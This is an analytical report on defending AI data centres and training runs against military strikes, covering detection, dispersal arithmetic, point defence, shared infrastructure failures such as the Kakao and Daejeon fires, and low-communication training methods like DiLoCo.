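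Parshall's study also leaves out sites that generate their own power. This gap matters less for large sites, because their power plants are visible from above. In April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus 1, when its owner had received permits for only 15. It remains unclear whether small sites that generate their own power can be hidden.

### Visible at home, hidden from an enemy

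The study assumes that the searcher can trust the meter readings. That assumption is reasonable for a government looking for private offenders on its own territory, but not for one that suspects a rival state, which could withhold or falsify the data. This difference matters as much for protection against attack as it does for arms control.

Satellite detection needs no one's permission, Koopmanschap and Barten point out, whereas aircraft need access to the airspace and electricity monitoring needs the utility's cooperation. A foreign enemy can therefore rely on satellites, while a government can also monitor electricity use and send inspectors within its own country. An enemy planning missile strikes could be unaware of a two-megawatt site in an ordinary commercial building even though the local power company knows about it.

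Spreading compute over many small sites may hide some of it from a foreign air force, but offers little protection from the host country's government. If a company builds abroad, the host government can read the sites' electricity meters and has the legal power to seize the machines.

An enemy could get the same information, most directly through cyber-espionage. About 85 per cent of American commercial meters are smart meters, which record consumption every hour or every 15 minutes. An enemy that stole these records could search them for steady loads, as a regulator would. Some of the buildings it found would be cold stores or telephone exchanges, and it could not send inspectors to check. No study cited here estimates how likely such a theft is to succeed.

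The home government can also learn more from network traffic than an enemy can. Officials in the Chinese province of Jiangsu found 4,502 internet addresses mining cryptocurrency because the machines were contacting known mining services. Only someone who controls the local network can test for mining by cutting off the internet, as engineers did in two villages in Dagestan, in southern Russia. Demand for electricity fell by 3.2 megawatts, which corresponded to about 900 mining machines.

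AI islands would be harder to find this way because they need to contact only one another, and not very often. Newer training methods reduce the exchanges between sites, often by a factor of 500, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025). When volunteers trained the model INTELLECT-1 over the internet, their computers exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. Kryś and colleagues think the volume of data and the addresses involved might still reveal a divided training run, but that detecting one would be hard unless cloud companies shared information with one another.

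Informants probably narrow the gap more than either. Many small sites together employ a lot of people, even if each employs only a few. Parshall reckons that each 16-chip island needs a technician's visit about once a year, so 131 islands would need one or two full-time technicians. Electricians, internet providers and building staff might also notice an unusual installation. Reuters found two people to confirm where Stargate UAE was, and an intelligence service could presumably have found them too.

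An enemy can look for data centres in public records. Many American local governments put permits online, but other places may publish nothing. Suppliers' documents are another source, since a data centre needs many specialised parts besides chips. But an owner with strong security could defeat most such methods, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Sales records are better for finding out who has chips than where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them, but had located the sites of only 15 per cent.

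Sites of 100 megawatts and more can hardly be hidden, because satellites, permits and news reports reveal them to everyone. Below about 10 megawatts, an enemy would probably know of some sites and miss others. It would also have years to find more, since a building that a permit or an informant reveals in peacetime will still be in the same place when a war starts. The owner may not know which of its sites the enemy has found.

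## How much spreading out helps against a strike

Even if an attacker has found all of an owner's sites, dispersal can still protect the compute, because the attacker has to divide its weapons among the sites. Simple arithmetic shows how much protection this gives and when it fails.

### A simple model

An owner divides its compute evenly among N sites, and an attacker divides W weapons evenly among the same sites, where W/N is a whole number. Each weapon has a probability p of disabling its target, independently of the others, so a site survives all W/N weapons with probability (1 − p)^(W/N). Because this probability is the same for every site, it is also the share of compute that the owner can expect to keep.

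If an attacker divides 20 weapons evenly among five sites, each site faces four. If each weapon has a 30 per cent chance of disabling its site, a site survives with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 per cent.

| Sites | Weapons per site | Expected surviving share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 4 | 24% |
| 10 | 2 | 49% |
| 20 | 1 | 70% |

If the owner has more sites than the attacker has weapons, some sites will not be attacked. An owner with forty sites would keep 85 per cent of the compute, because twenty of the sites would face one weapon each and the rest would face none.

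These numbers are invented, and the real p would depend on the weapon and the building. But in the formula, the share of compute that survives depends on the number of weapons per site. Ten sites attacked with 200 weapons keep only 0.1 per cent of the compute, the same share as one site attacked with 20. To keep about half, the owner needs one site for every two weapons. A rival that can build drones much faster than the owner can open sites will eventually overcome any fixed number of sites.

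### Twenty halls or twenty sites

Distance by itself does not change the formula's result. If the same compute is in 20 separate halls on one campus, each with its own power, cooling and network links, and no weapon can damage two halls at once, the formula gives the same 70 per cent as for 20 distant sites.

Lynch and Molani (2026), in *Dispersion Will Not Save You*, reach a similar conclusion about troops and vehicles. Most artillery shells are unguided and damage whatever is near where they land, so an army that spreads out loses less to each shell. An attack drone steers towards one target and usually destroys only that, however close the next target is. Since April 2026, Ukraine has used large numbers of such drones against Russian supply trucks as far as 200 kilometres away. Lynch and Molani argue that dispersal does not improve survival against an attacker with plenty of drones, but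 that hardening still helps fixed positions.

The formula supports the case for hardening. If thicker walls and roofs cut each weapon's chance of success from 30 to 10 per cent, five sites keep 66 per cent of the compute under the same attack, which is more than ten ordinary sites would keep.

However, a truck carries its own engine, while the halls on a data centre campus usually share a substation, a cooling plant or a network link. A real campus of 20 halls would therefore keep between 0.1 and 70 per cent, depending on how much its halls share and whether the attacker hits the shared parts. Much of the benefit of separate sites comes from not sharing these parts.

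Separate sites can also be harder to find. If an attacker with 20 weapons knows of only ten of the owner's 20 sites, it can send two weapons at each, and the owner keeps about 75 per cent of its compute, compared with 70 per cent if all the sites were known. Concealment makes a larger difference if the attacker has 200 weapons. With all 20 sites known, each would face ten weapons, and only 3 per cent of the compute would survive. With ten sites hidden, the owner keeps half. Concealment therefore helps most against an attacker with enough weapons to destroy nearly all the sites if it could find them. Yandex has tried this since the October strikes, opening what Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost* calls secret availability zones.

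Distance helps if it makes a site harder to reach. If half the weapons fail to arrive because the sites are far from the border, each weapon's chance of success falls from 30 to 15 per cent, and 20 sites keep 85 per cent of the compute instead of 70 per cent. A single distant campus would also benefit, but it would still keep only 4 per cent.

### When point defence does better

The example so far has not included any attempt to shoot the weapons down. If the defender has 20 interceptors, each of which stops one incoming weapon, and all of them protect a single campus, they stop all 20 weapons and the owner loses nothing.

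If the owner has ten sites, it can put two interceptors at each. The attacker's best plan is to send five weapons at each of four sites, rather than two at every site, which the interceptors would stop. At each of the four sites, the interceptors stop two weapons and three get through, so the site survives with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34 per cent. The other six sites are untouched, so the owner can expect to keep about 74 per cent of its compute, and 12 of its 20 interceptors go unused.

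Dispersal can therefore do worse than concentration, but only where point defence is almost perfect. If each interceptor stops its weapon only nine times out of ten, each weapon has a 3 per cent chance of disabling the campus, and the campus has about a 54 per cent chance (0.97^20) of surviving all 20. The ten sites still keep about 73 per cent. The two layouts do equally well when interceptors succeed about 95 per cent of the time.

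The campus is just as exposed to an attacker with more weapons than expected. If 40 weapons are fired and each of the 20 interceptors stops one, the other 20 get through and the campus is back at 0.1 per cent, while the ten sites keep about 47 per cent.

By this arithmetic, an owner would do best with a defended campus of 20 independent halls. With interceptors that work nine times out of ten, it could expect to keep 97 per cent of its compute after an attack with 20 weapons. Making the halls independent would be difficult, because companies build campuses largely to share resources between halls.

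Recent wars suggest that defenders cannot count on having enough interceptors. IntelliNews' comment piece *Could Iran target undersea cables* reports that the UAE faced more than 1,400 missiles and drones in the opening days of the Iran war, and that manufacturers make only about 12 SM-3 interceptors a year. The SM-3 is for ballistic missiles, so its production rate is a poor guide to defence against drones, which armies can also shoot down with cheaper weapons. For small drones, the Mitchell Institute (2026), an American air power research group, calls point defence "necessary but insufficient" and recommends hardening, dispersal and decoys as well.

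### How much has to survive

An owner most needs to know how likely it is to keep enough compute to do its work, and an average can obscure this. A company that answers users' requests might manage on half its sites, while one with no slack might need nearly all of them.

Suppose each of ten sites independently has a 0.7 probability of surviving an attack. On average, seven survive. The table gives the chance that at least a given number survive. The last column adds a 20 per cent chance of a common-cause failure that disables all ten.

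| Sites the owner needs | Chance of keeping enough | With a 20% chance of common-cause failure |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | more than 99% | 80% |
| 5 | 95% | 76% |
| 7 | 65% | 52% |
| 9 | 15% | 12% |

A single campus that survives with probability 0.7 has a 70 per cent chance of keeping enough capacity, however much its owner needs, because it keeps either everything or nothing. Dispersal across ten sites is much better than this for an owner that needs only five of them, slightly worse for one that needs seven, and far worse for one that needs nine. Without spare capacity, dispersal makes a total loss unlikely but a partial loss almost certain, because the chance that all ten sites survive is under 3 per cent.

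The last column also shows why adding sites is not enough. With 100 sites instead of ten, an owner that needed half of them would be almost sure to keep enough if the sites failed independently. But if there is a 20 per cent chance that one event disables them all, the owner's chance of keeping enough cannot rise above 80 per cent, however many sites it adds. Removing whatever the sites share would help more.

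Availability zones, too, protect customers well only if they fail independently. If two independent zones each have a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given week, the chance that both fail that week is 0.01 per cent. The security blog flyingpenguin's *Datacenters Are America’s National Security Blunder Vulnerable to Small Drones* points out that an enemy deliberately causes several failures at once, as Iran did when it disabled two AWS zones in the UAE.

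### Power grids

Drones have to reach each site separately, but a blackout can stop every site on the same grid once the backup fuel runs out. The Pentagon's planned marketplace for cloud services therefore requires providers to have data centres at least 400 miles (about 640 kilometres) apart and on separate power grids (Herzinger, 2026, *Gathering Clouds*). Distance alone doesn't guarantee separate grids, because the largest American grid, the Eastern Interconnection, stretches from the Atlantic coast to the Great Plains.

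A second grid helps only an owner with enough spare capacity to run on one grid, and it can leave other owners worse off. Suppose the ten sites in the table are split evenly between two grids, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of failing. If the owner needs three sites, its chance of keeping enough rises from 80 per cent on one grid to 91 per cent on two. If it needs five, its chance falls from 76 to 66 per cent, because at least one grid is more likely to fail when there are two, and all five sites on the other grid must then survive.

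A large data centre can also endanger the grid its neighbours depend on. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) warns that a sudden change of more than 100 megawatts in one site's demand could start a chain of failures across connected networks. Data centres have already disconnected unexpectedly from the Eastern and Texas grids, which led the industry to change how it monitors such large users. A strike that suddenly shut down one large campus might therefore disrupt power to others, although there is no known case of this.

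Hackers could interrupt many utility supplies at once without using up any weapons. In February 2024, the American cybersecurity agency CISA reported that China had kept access to the networks of American power, water, transport and communications operators for at least five years. It said the aim was to disrupt them in a conflict over Taiwan. The FBI identified about 200 affected organisations, including a small-town utility in Massachusetts. According to the American Security Project, many of the water utilities serving large groups of data centres have very few IT staff. An owner with ten well-guarded sites may still depend on ten utilities that are much easier to attack.

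### Two fires in South Korea

Sharing software between sites can undo the benefit of dispersal as completely as sharing a power line. On 15 October 2022, a fire broke out in the battery room of a data centre in Pangyo, near Seoul. The building housed servers of Kakao, which runs the messaging app KakaoTalk, and of the internet company Naver. The backup power supply was in the same room as the batteries and failed with them, according to Daum's *ICT Ministry completes its probe of Kakao service outage*.

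Both companies had other data centres, but Naver recovered much faster. It had duplicated its services across sites and restored most of the functions it lost within 20 minutes to 12 hours, while Kakao needed more than 127 hours. Kakao had a backup system at another site, but its staff could authorise the switch only through servers in the building that had lost power. Choi and Cha report in *Announcement of Digital Service Disruption Investigation Results by Relevant Ministries* that government investigators identified Kakao's operation and management tools as the main cause of the delay.

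Kakao's own inquiry found further problems, as Lee (2022) describes. The company had kept the backups of some systems inside the Pangyo building. Its other sites did not have enough free capacity to replace all of Pangyo, so it could not recover fully until the power came back. Its employees normally coordinated through KakaoTalk and another Kakao app, and both were down.

In the model's terms, Kakao had several sites, but its core services effectively had only one. A few days without electricity were enough to disrupt those services, so the fire did not have to destroy the servers.

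The second fire happened partly because of the first. After the Pangyo fire, South Korea's National Information Resources Service, which runs government computer systems, decided to move the batteries in its computer rooms to a basement. On 26 September 2025, the batteries at its Daejeon centre caught fire during this work. Financial News' *BAI* (2026) reports that state auditors blamed unregistered subcontractors for failing to cut the power fully before dismantling the battery racks.

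The fire burned for nearly 22 hours and took 647 government systems offline, including 436 that served the public, according to The Korea Times (2025). It directly damaged only 96. The operators shut down the other 551 as a precaution, according to Asia Economy's *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway... Government to Sequentially Restart NIRS Computer Systems*. A missile that hit one hall of a large campus could also take the other halls offline, since firefighters may need the power off in every hall.

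The government had other centres, in Gwangju and Daegu. The business news site Bizhankook reports that they could exchange backup data with Daejeon but were not running live copies of its services. Asia Economy's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025) reports that only 28 of the 647 systems had a standby server ready to take over, and that none of the 96 damaged systems did. A shared drive with no outside copy burned, and about 191,000 civil servants lost the documents they had stored on it.

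Restoring all services took 95 days, and the auditors put the total damage at 351.1 billion won (about $260 million), according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026). Recovery took longer because the agency had set no target times for it and began with the most badly damaged rooms instead of the most important systems. Of the 58 systems that should have come first, 12 were down for more than three weeks.

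Herzinger, who works for Microsoft and discloses that his employer stands to gain from his argument, cites both fires as evidence that centralised infrastructure is fragile. The Daejeon fire fits that argument well, but the main lesson of Pangyo is that several sites give little protection unless each can take over without the others, which a company can only be sure of by testing. After the Pangyo fire, the government told Naver, which had coped well, to rehearse the complete destruction of its main data centre.

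### Undersea cables

Data centres in different Gulf countries may have separate owners and power grids but still depend on the same few cables. In October 2026, two senior Iranian security officials told Reuters that Tehran had drawn up detailed plans to attack undersea cables in the Gulf if the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. A Revolutionary Guards official had said publicly that Iran could target seven major cables beneath the Strait of Hormuz (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes*, 2026).

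An attack on the cables in the strait would have little effect on the world as a whole, because less than 1 per cent of international bandwidth passes through it, according to Alan Mauldin of the research firm TeleGeography. Routes through the Red Sea carry about 3 per cent of international demand. Iran has not threatened the cables there, but its Houthi allies in Yemen could help with an attack. For the Gulf states, the damage would depend on how much traffic operators could move to other cables and to land routes, and nobody has published an estimate of that.

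One of the Iranian officials said Iran would also try to prevent repairs. This may be the most serious part of the threat, because repairs can be slow even in peacetime. *Data Centers on the 21st Century Battlefield* (Rough, 2025) reports that they took 49 days after a 2006 earthquake off Taiwan. In a war, repair crews would also face higher insurance costs and delays in getting permits to enter territorial waters.

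Some caution about the threat is warranted because the officials were anonymous and gave few details. Alex Vatanka of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, thinks such warnings are meant to make Gulf governments and American companies press President Trump to avoid another war. But cables can also be cut unintentionally. In 2024, a merchant ship that the Houthis had attacked drifted through the Red Sea and cut cables with its anchor, according to the Sunday Times' *The Hormuz digital chokepoint* (2026).

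Spreading data centres across the Gulf would do little against this threat, because an owner with sites in three Gulf states could lose its outside connections to all of them at once.

### Spare parts, spare machines and staff

An attack on several sites also creates several repair jobs at once. Suppose drones destroy the main transformer at each of four of an owner's ten sites, and the owner has one spare. The owner can repair one site quickly, but the other three have to wait for deliveries. The Foreign Policy Research Institute notes that even small shortages of transformer steel or copper can delay new data centres by years. Repairs would compete with new construction for the same materials.

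Sites in different places often contain the same equipment. Only a few suppliers make the controls for cooling, power distribution and fire suppression, according to the American Security Project. Shared equipment makes repairs simpler, because a part from one site fits another, but a single flaw could affect every site an owner has.

Spare capacity also has to suit the work being moved. Russia has 4.2 gigawatts of data centre capacity, about 67 times that of Yandex's Kaluga site, but Digital Economic Security Lab's *Data centre warfare* (2026) points out that much of it is for cryptocurrency mining and cannot host government or financial services.

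Specialist staff are harder to keep in reserve than spare parts. After an accident at a single building, a shortage of people slowed Kakao's recovery even once the power was back. If three distant sites were damaged in the same week, the same experts might have to choose which to repair first.

### What dispersal costs

The largest cost is duplicated equipment. In the threshold example, an owner that needs five sites has to build ten to be 95 per cent sure of keeping enough. If each site has 100 megawatts, the owner builds 1,000 megawatts to keep 500. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, the extra 500 megawatts cost about $19 billion. If there is also a 20 per cent chance of common-cause failure, the owner can be only 76 per cent sure of keeping enough with the same ten sites.

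The owner can use the extra machines in peacetime, for instance to run experiments that it could stop in an emergency. But if it comes to depend on them, they are no longer spare, and the temptation to rely on them is strong when compute is scarce. Governments skimp on backups too. South Korea had not built a full duplicate of its Daejeon systems because of budget limits, according to an editorial in Financial News (2025).

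Companies have concentrated their infrastructure because doing so is cheaper. Stein (2026), in *How drone warfare is rewriting the economics of infrastructure*, argues that cheap drones are turning this cost advantage into a security risk. An owner therefore has to weigh the yearly savings from concentration against the risk of an attack that may never happen.

More sites also mean more perimeter to guard. A square campus of one square kilometre has four kilometres of fence. Ten square sites with the same total area have about 12.6 kilometres of fence in total. Each site needs its own gates, cameras and round-the-clock guards, and a small site may need nearly as many guards as a large one.

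Attackers can sabotage a data centre without missiles. Protesters and groups opposed to AI have attacked generators and other outdoor equipment at American data centres with homemade explosives, according to the American Security Project. Suppose a site has a 2 per cent chance each year of being put out of action by sabotage. An owner with one campus then has a 2 per cent chance of losing all its compute each year. With ten sites, the chance of losing at least one is 18 per cent, but each loss removes only a tenth of the compute, so the average yearly loss is the same. If the owner spreads the same security budget over ten sites and the risk at each doubles to 4 per cent, the average loss also doubles.

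Employees and contractors may be a bigger danger than intruders. According to industry surveys cited by the American Security Project, insiders cause five times as many breaches as outsiders, and no federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to an AI data centre. An owner with ten sites has more employees and contractors to vet than an owner with one. Someone who can get into the software that manages all ten sites may be able to disable them together, however far apart they are.

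## How far AI work can be divided among sites

An owner that keeps seven of its ten equal sites after an attack still has 70 per cent of its compute, but may still do much more or much less than 70 per cent of its work. Stored files are safe if one surviving site has a copy. A service that answers requests loses capacity roughly in proportion to the chips it loses. A training run may stop, because in ordinary training every chip waits for all the others.

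### Copies of data and weights

Model weights are small compared with the machines that produce them. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. A 10-gigabit-per-second link can copy that to another continent in about 13 minutes.

An unfinished training run takes up more space, because the training software keeps extra records for each parameter. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) gives a total of 16 bytes per parameter, or about 8.6 terabytes for a model with 535 billion parameters. The same link could send a copy of the run, called a checkpoint, in just under two hours. If the training site were destroyed or seized, an owner that had sent a checkpoint to a distant site every 12 hours would lose at most about 14 hours of training, including the transfer time.

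Large datasets take longer to move. A petabyte (1,000 terabytes) would take about nine days on that link, and Yandex's customers had only about a day between the first strike and the second. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (Shah and Blier, 2026) notes that many cloud providers charge little for storage but a lot for moving data out. Customers therefore have a reason to put off making the copy they would need if a site were attacked.

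To avoid losing its most recent changes, a bank also has to wait for a distant site to confirm each payment before accepting it. According to Verda's *Datacenter-as-a-Computer (DaaC) and the Path to Global-DaaC for LLM Training*, this adds about 10 milliseconds over 1,000 kilometres of fibre. Few customers would notice the delay. With secret model weights, however, every extra copy is another that somebody could steal.

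### Answering requests

A site that runs a model must hold all of the model's weights in its chips' memory. An Nvidia B200 chip holds about 199 gigabytes, so a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter needs at least six of them, plus memory for users' conversations. These chips have to exchange data quickly while they work on an answer. Nvidia's newer systems therefore connect all 72 chips in a rack directly. SkyPilot's *Grace Blackwell needs a new scheduler* explains that both inference and training benefit from such links.

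A single rack is therefore a reasonable minimum for running a very large model, and smaller models need less. An owner could divide inference among far more sites than it would want to guard.

Spare capacity is a tighter limit. If an owner has two equal sites and wants to survive the loss of either, it can use only half its chips in normal times. With four sites it can use 75 per cent, and with eight, 87.5 per cent. Dispersal therefore reduces the spare capacity needed to survive the loss of one site. But Ukraine hit three of Yandex's six sites in four days, and an owner with eight sites would have to leave 37.5 per cent of its chips idle to survive the loss of three.

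An owner without enough spare chips can ration requests or switch users to a smaller model. It can also take chips away from training, and in an emergency it could stop training altogether. *Improving training time and GPU utilization in geo-distributed language model training* (Gandhi, Tandon and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that lets chips do part of the work of inference when they would otherwise sit idle during a training run.

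### Why ordinary training ties sites together

In ordinary training, many copies of the model run at once, each on its own batch of data. Each copy computes a gradient, which shows how to change each parameter to reduce the model's errors. The copies then average their gradients and all apply the same change. Engineers call this synchronous training because no copy can begin a new step until every copy has finished the previous one.

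One slow or broken chip can hold up all the others in a training run. *Agora* (2026), a proposal for training over the open internet, cites Meta's Llama 3 run, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Sur, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Microsoft reduce such stoppages in their largest clusters with a network protocol that sends data around failed links, and that they have trained recent frontier models with it. The protocol does not make up for the loss of a whole building.

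Sites that train together also have to exchange a great deal of data. Mehboob and Zink (2026), in *PowerScale*, give a formula for the time one exchange takes:

time = 2d/c + D/B

The time needed to send an update between sites depends much less on distance than on bandwidth, the amount of data the link can carry per second. For a 16-gigabyte update sent 1,000 kilometres over a 10-gigabit-per-second link, the distance adds about 0.01 seconds, while sending the data at that bandwidth takes 12.8 seconds. Shah and Blier estimate that exchanging full updates of a trillion one-byte parameters every second would require links of about 10 terabits per second, a thousand times the capacity in this example.

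Memory also limits how training can be divided among sites. Wojdyla's model with 535 billion parameters needs at least 44 B200 chips to hold a single copy during training. An owner can split one copy between sites, but the sites then have to exchange data constantly during every training step. Splitting the training data is easier because the sites exchange only updates, but each site then needs enough memory for a whole copy of the model. The 16-chip islands in Parshall's study could hold at most about 80 billion parameters, unless they moved some of what they stored to slower memory.

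### DiLoCo

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a method that lets sites exchange updates far less often. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, short for Distributed Low-Communication, train one copy of the model on each of M islands. The method repeats this cycle:

1. All islands start from the same weights, θ_old.
2. Each island trains alone for H steps on its own share of the data and arrives at its own weights, θ_m.
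3. Each island subtracts its new weights from the old ones. The difference is Δ_m = θ_old − θ_m.
4. The islands average their differences: Δ = (Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_M)/M.
5. An "outer" update turns the average into new shared weights, θ_new = OuterOpt(θ_old, Δ), and every island continues from these.

Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00, and two islands change it to 0.90 and 0.96. The differences are 0.10 and 0.04, which average 0.07. The simplest outer update subtracts that average from the old value and gives 0.93, which is the average of the two islands' results. DiLoCo's outer update also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds, which produces a much better model than plain averaging.

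Exchanging updates every H training steps instead of every step divides the total traffic by H. Using eight separate groups of processors, Douillard and colleagues matched the performance of ordinary training on a standard collection of web text with 500 times less communication.

The reduction in traffic helps less than the average suggests if each island sends all its data at once. With a 20-gigabyte model, one-second training steps and H = 500, each island sends an average of only 0.32 gigabits per second. But it has to send all 20 gigabytes after the 500 steps, which takes 160 seconds on a one-gigabit-per-second link. If the chips wait, they are idle for about a quarter of the time. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the weights into fragments and sends them at different times while the chips continue to train.

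Researchers disagree about whether the resulting models are as good. Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) objected in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* that most tests compared how well the models predicted text, not how well they did useful tasks after further training. In their own experiments, a version of DiLoCo did worse than ordinary training.

### Decoupled DiLoCo

The original DiLoCo still makes every island wait for the slowest one at the end of each round. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, published by a Google team in April 2026, describes a version in which islands never wait for one another. They send fragments of their weights to a central synchroniser, which merges them and sends back the result.

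The synchroniser needs contributions from only a minimum number of islands, called the quorum. In most of the experiments the quorum was one, so training could continue as long as one island was working. The synchroniser gives more weight to islands that have processed more data, and none to an island that is missing. It also waits briefly for late islands if there is time to spare. In a test with chips of different speeds, a quorum of one without this wait cut the average score on image tasks from 37.6 to 25.7, and adding the wait brought it back to 37.0.

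An island that has been out of the training run for a long time copies the current weights and training records from a healthy island, applies the updates that arrived during the transfer, and rejoins the run.

The team tested how much this helps by simulating clusters in which each chip failed about once a year. The table shows the share of chip time that went into useful training.

| Islands | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
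|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| 2 | 94% | 70% | 54% |
| 4 | 96% | 82% | 73% |
| 8 | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| 16 | 99% | 93% | 86% |

With 2.4 million chips, one fails every 13 seconds on average, and the system needs tens of seconds to rearrange itself after each failure. Each failure pauses all the chips if they form a single group, but only a sixteenth of them if they are divided into 16 islands.

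The figures for one island assume a system that can drop broken chips and carry on. Without that ability, the share at 2.4 million chips would be 18 per cent. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026), which announced the method, compared its 88 per cent at 1.2 million chips with 27 per cent for ordinary training that also lacks this ability. The fairer comparison at that size is with the 58 per cent for ordinary training that has it.

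The assumed failure rate is also high. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips, and the interruptions it recorded amount to one per chip roughly every six years. Clusters of millions of chips are more plausible. A 10-gigawatt training run, a scenario in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, would use about 3.7 million.

The method also requires much less bandwidth. The next table shows how many gigabits per second a model with five billion parameters would need to keep its chips computing 95 per cent of the time. The figures again come from simulations with one-second steps.

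| Method | Two data centres | Eight data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 113 | 198 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo with compressed updates | 0.49 | 0.84 |

If bandwidth needs grew in proportion to model size, training a trillion-parameter model across eight sites would take about 170 gigabits per second with compressed updates and about 40,000 with ordinary training. An ordinary internet connection would be too slow for either method, but a large company could rent or build a link fast enough for compressed updates without much trouble.

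The real runs were much smaller than the simulated ones. The team used about a thousand chips and mostly trained models of two to nine billion parameters. The team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model on eight islands of chips spread across the United States, connected by links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. This run was more than 20 times faster than ordinary training over the same links. The team calls the comparison "somewhat contrived", because nobody would attempt a large ordinary run without first arranging more bandwidth.

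In the comparison Douillard published, models trained on islands were about as good as those trained in the ordinary way, with average scores of 64.1 per cent and 64.4 per cent respectively. Results after further training were more mixed. A model trained on islands scored lower than an ordinary one on a test of knowledge (18.6 against 21.4) but higher on mathematics (35.4 against 23.8). These results address part of Acker and colleagues' objection, but they don't show whether the method would work as well for a model a hundred times larger.

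### Broken chips and destroyed sites

Decoupled DiLoCo is designed to cope with unreliable hardware, and its simulation is a poor model of a war. The simulated failures are random, spread evenly over the cluster, and temporary. A missile removes all the chips at a site at once, probably for good, and another may hit a different site the following night. Douillard says that training also continued in tests where whole islands of chips dropped out. Those tests are closer to a strike, but the islands later came back.

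*Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes a real training run that used DiLoCo to train a small model on three supercomputers. The system assigned each site blocks of training data and took back unfinished blocks when a site left. Sites left four times, and no block was lost or used twice. However, the model was noticeably worse than one trained in a single place, with a perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) of 34.7 instead of 28.2. The paper concludes that such training is currently "operational rather than competitive", meaning that it makes use of scattered machines but doesn't produce a better model.

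An attacker might try to stop a run by destroying the synchroniser instead of the islands. The Google team made the synchroniser hard to break by accident. It runs on ordinary processors instead of AI chips, and it has one part for each island, which keeps working if that island fails. If all the parts were in one building, though, an attacker could disable the synchroniser by destroying that building. The islands could go on training, but their weights would drift apart.

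The synchroniser should be much cheaper to protect than an island, because the synchroniser does little computing and needs little power. The owner could keep a standby at another site, with regular copies of the weights. The team's fallback for extreme failures is to restart from a checkpoint, so the owner would also need to know in advance where the new synchroniser would run and who could start it. Otherwise the standby could be as hard to switch on as Kakao's backup system was in 2022.

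Other designs have no central synchroniser. Shah and Blier propose that network equipment merge the updates as they travel between islands, in small groups that change each round. They work for the foundation behind the network they use as their example, and their design would make training depend on that network's equipment. When machines coordinate directly with one another, no single failure stops the run, but as of 2025 Kryś and colleagues knew of no training system that was fully independent of central control.

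### Reinforcement learning

The training described so far teaches a model to predict data. Developers usually then improve the model by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and receives scores, and software adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This kind of training is easier to divide among sites because most of the machines only generate attempts, which is inference, while one group of chips, the trainer, updates the weights.

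Dividing this work among sites is difficult because the trainer has to send new weights to all the other machines after every step. Sending a 16-gigabyte model takes 1.3 seconds at 100 gigabits per second but 128 seconds at one gigabit per second. Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *AuroraRL* that only about 1 per cent of the parameters change in a typical step. By sending only the changes, they cut the traffic 79-fold, so the same update would take under two seconds on the slow link. In tests on up to four regions in North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific, their system came within 9 per cent of the speed of a single data centre with fast links.

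Those models had 4 to 14 billion parameters, but companies already train much larger ones this way. The software company Cursor trained its Composer 2 model, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, on AI chips in three regions. Ruan and colleagues report that the run survived partial outages without restarting. Those outages affected the machines that generated attempts and the simulated environments in which the model worked, but not the trainer. Destroying the trainer would stop the run until the owner loaded a checkpoint onto another large group of chips.

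### Linked sites in industry

Companies have been training models across several sites for years, mainly because no single place could supply enough electricity. According to Kryś and colleagues, OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 this way and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5, though neither company has said how far apart the sites were. Microsoft links data centres in different American states into an "AI superfactory". Mehboob and Zink describe this as splitting the model between sites, which needs constant traffic over dedicated links and would work badly over an ordinary network.

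Such links often use dark fibre, which is cable already in the ground but not in use. Chuang's *Dark fiber essential for next-gen distributed AI centers* (2026) reports that the head of Taiwan's national computing centre considers it essential for AI centres spread over several sites. In October 2026, WhiteFiber began selling access to two data centres 83 kilometres apart that work as one cluster over 12 strands of dark fibre, according to Lagonsin's *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (2026). WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026), an advertisement by one of the suppliers, gives the link's capacity as 136 terabits per second and its round-trip delay as 0.9 milliseconds. A link this fast is enough for ordinary synchronous training of a very large model, so owners of sites this close together have little need for DiLoCo.

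These arrangements solve the problem of power but can make a training run easier to stop. If two sites train synchronously, the run stops when either site fails or someone cuts the cable between them. Suppose the two sites and the cable each have an independent 10 per cent chance of being lost in a war. The run then has a 73 per cent chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) of continuing without interruption, compared with 90 per cent on a single site. A second cable on a different route would help, but the run would still depend on both sites.

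Linked sites also tend to be close together. In an older survey, the research firm SemiAnalysis found groups of Google data centres within tens of miles of one another. The sites in such a group are far enough apart to draw on several substations, but a drone that can reach one data centre can probably reach the rest.

### Losing one site of eight

Suppose an owner is training a model on eight equal sites, and the run should take 80 days. On day 40, a strike permanently destroys one site. The eight sites would have finished the remaining half of the work in 40 days, but seven need about 46. Without replacement chips, the run therefore cannot finish before day 86, whatever the training method.

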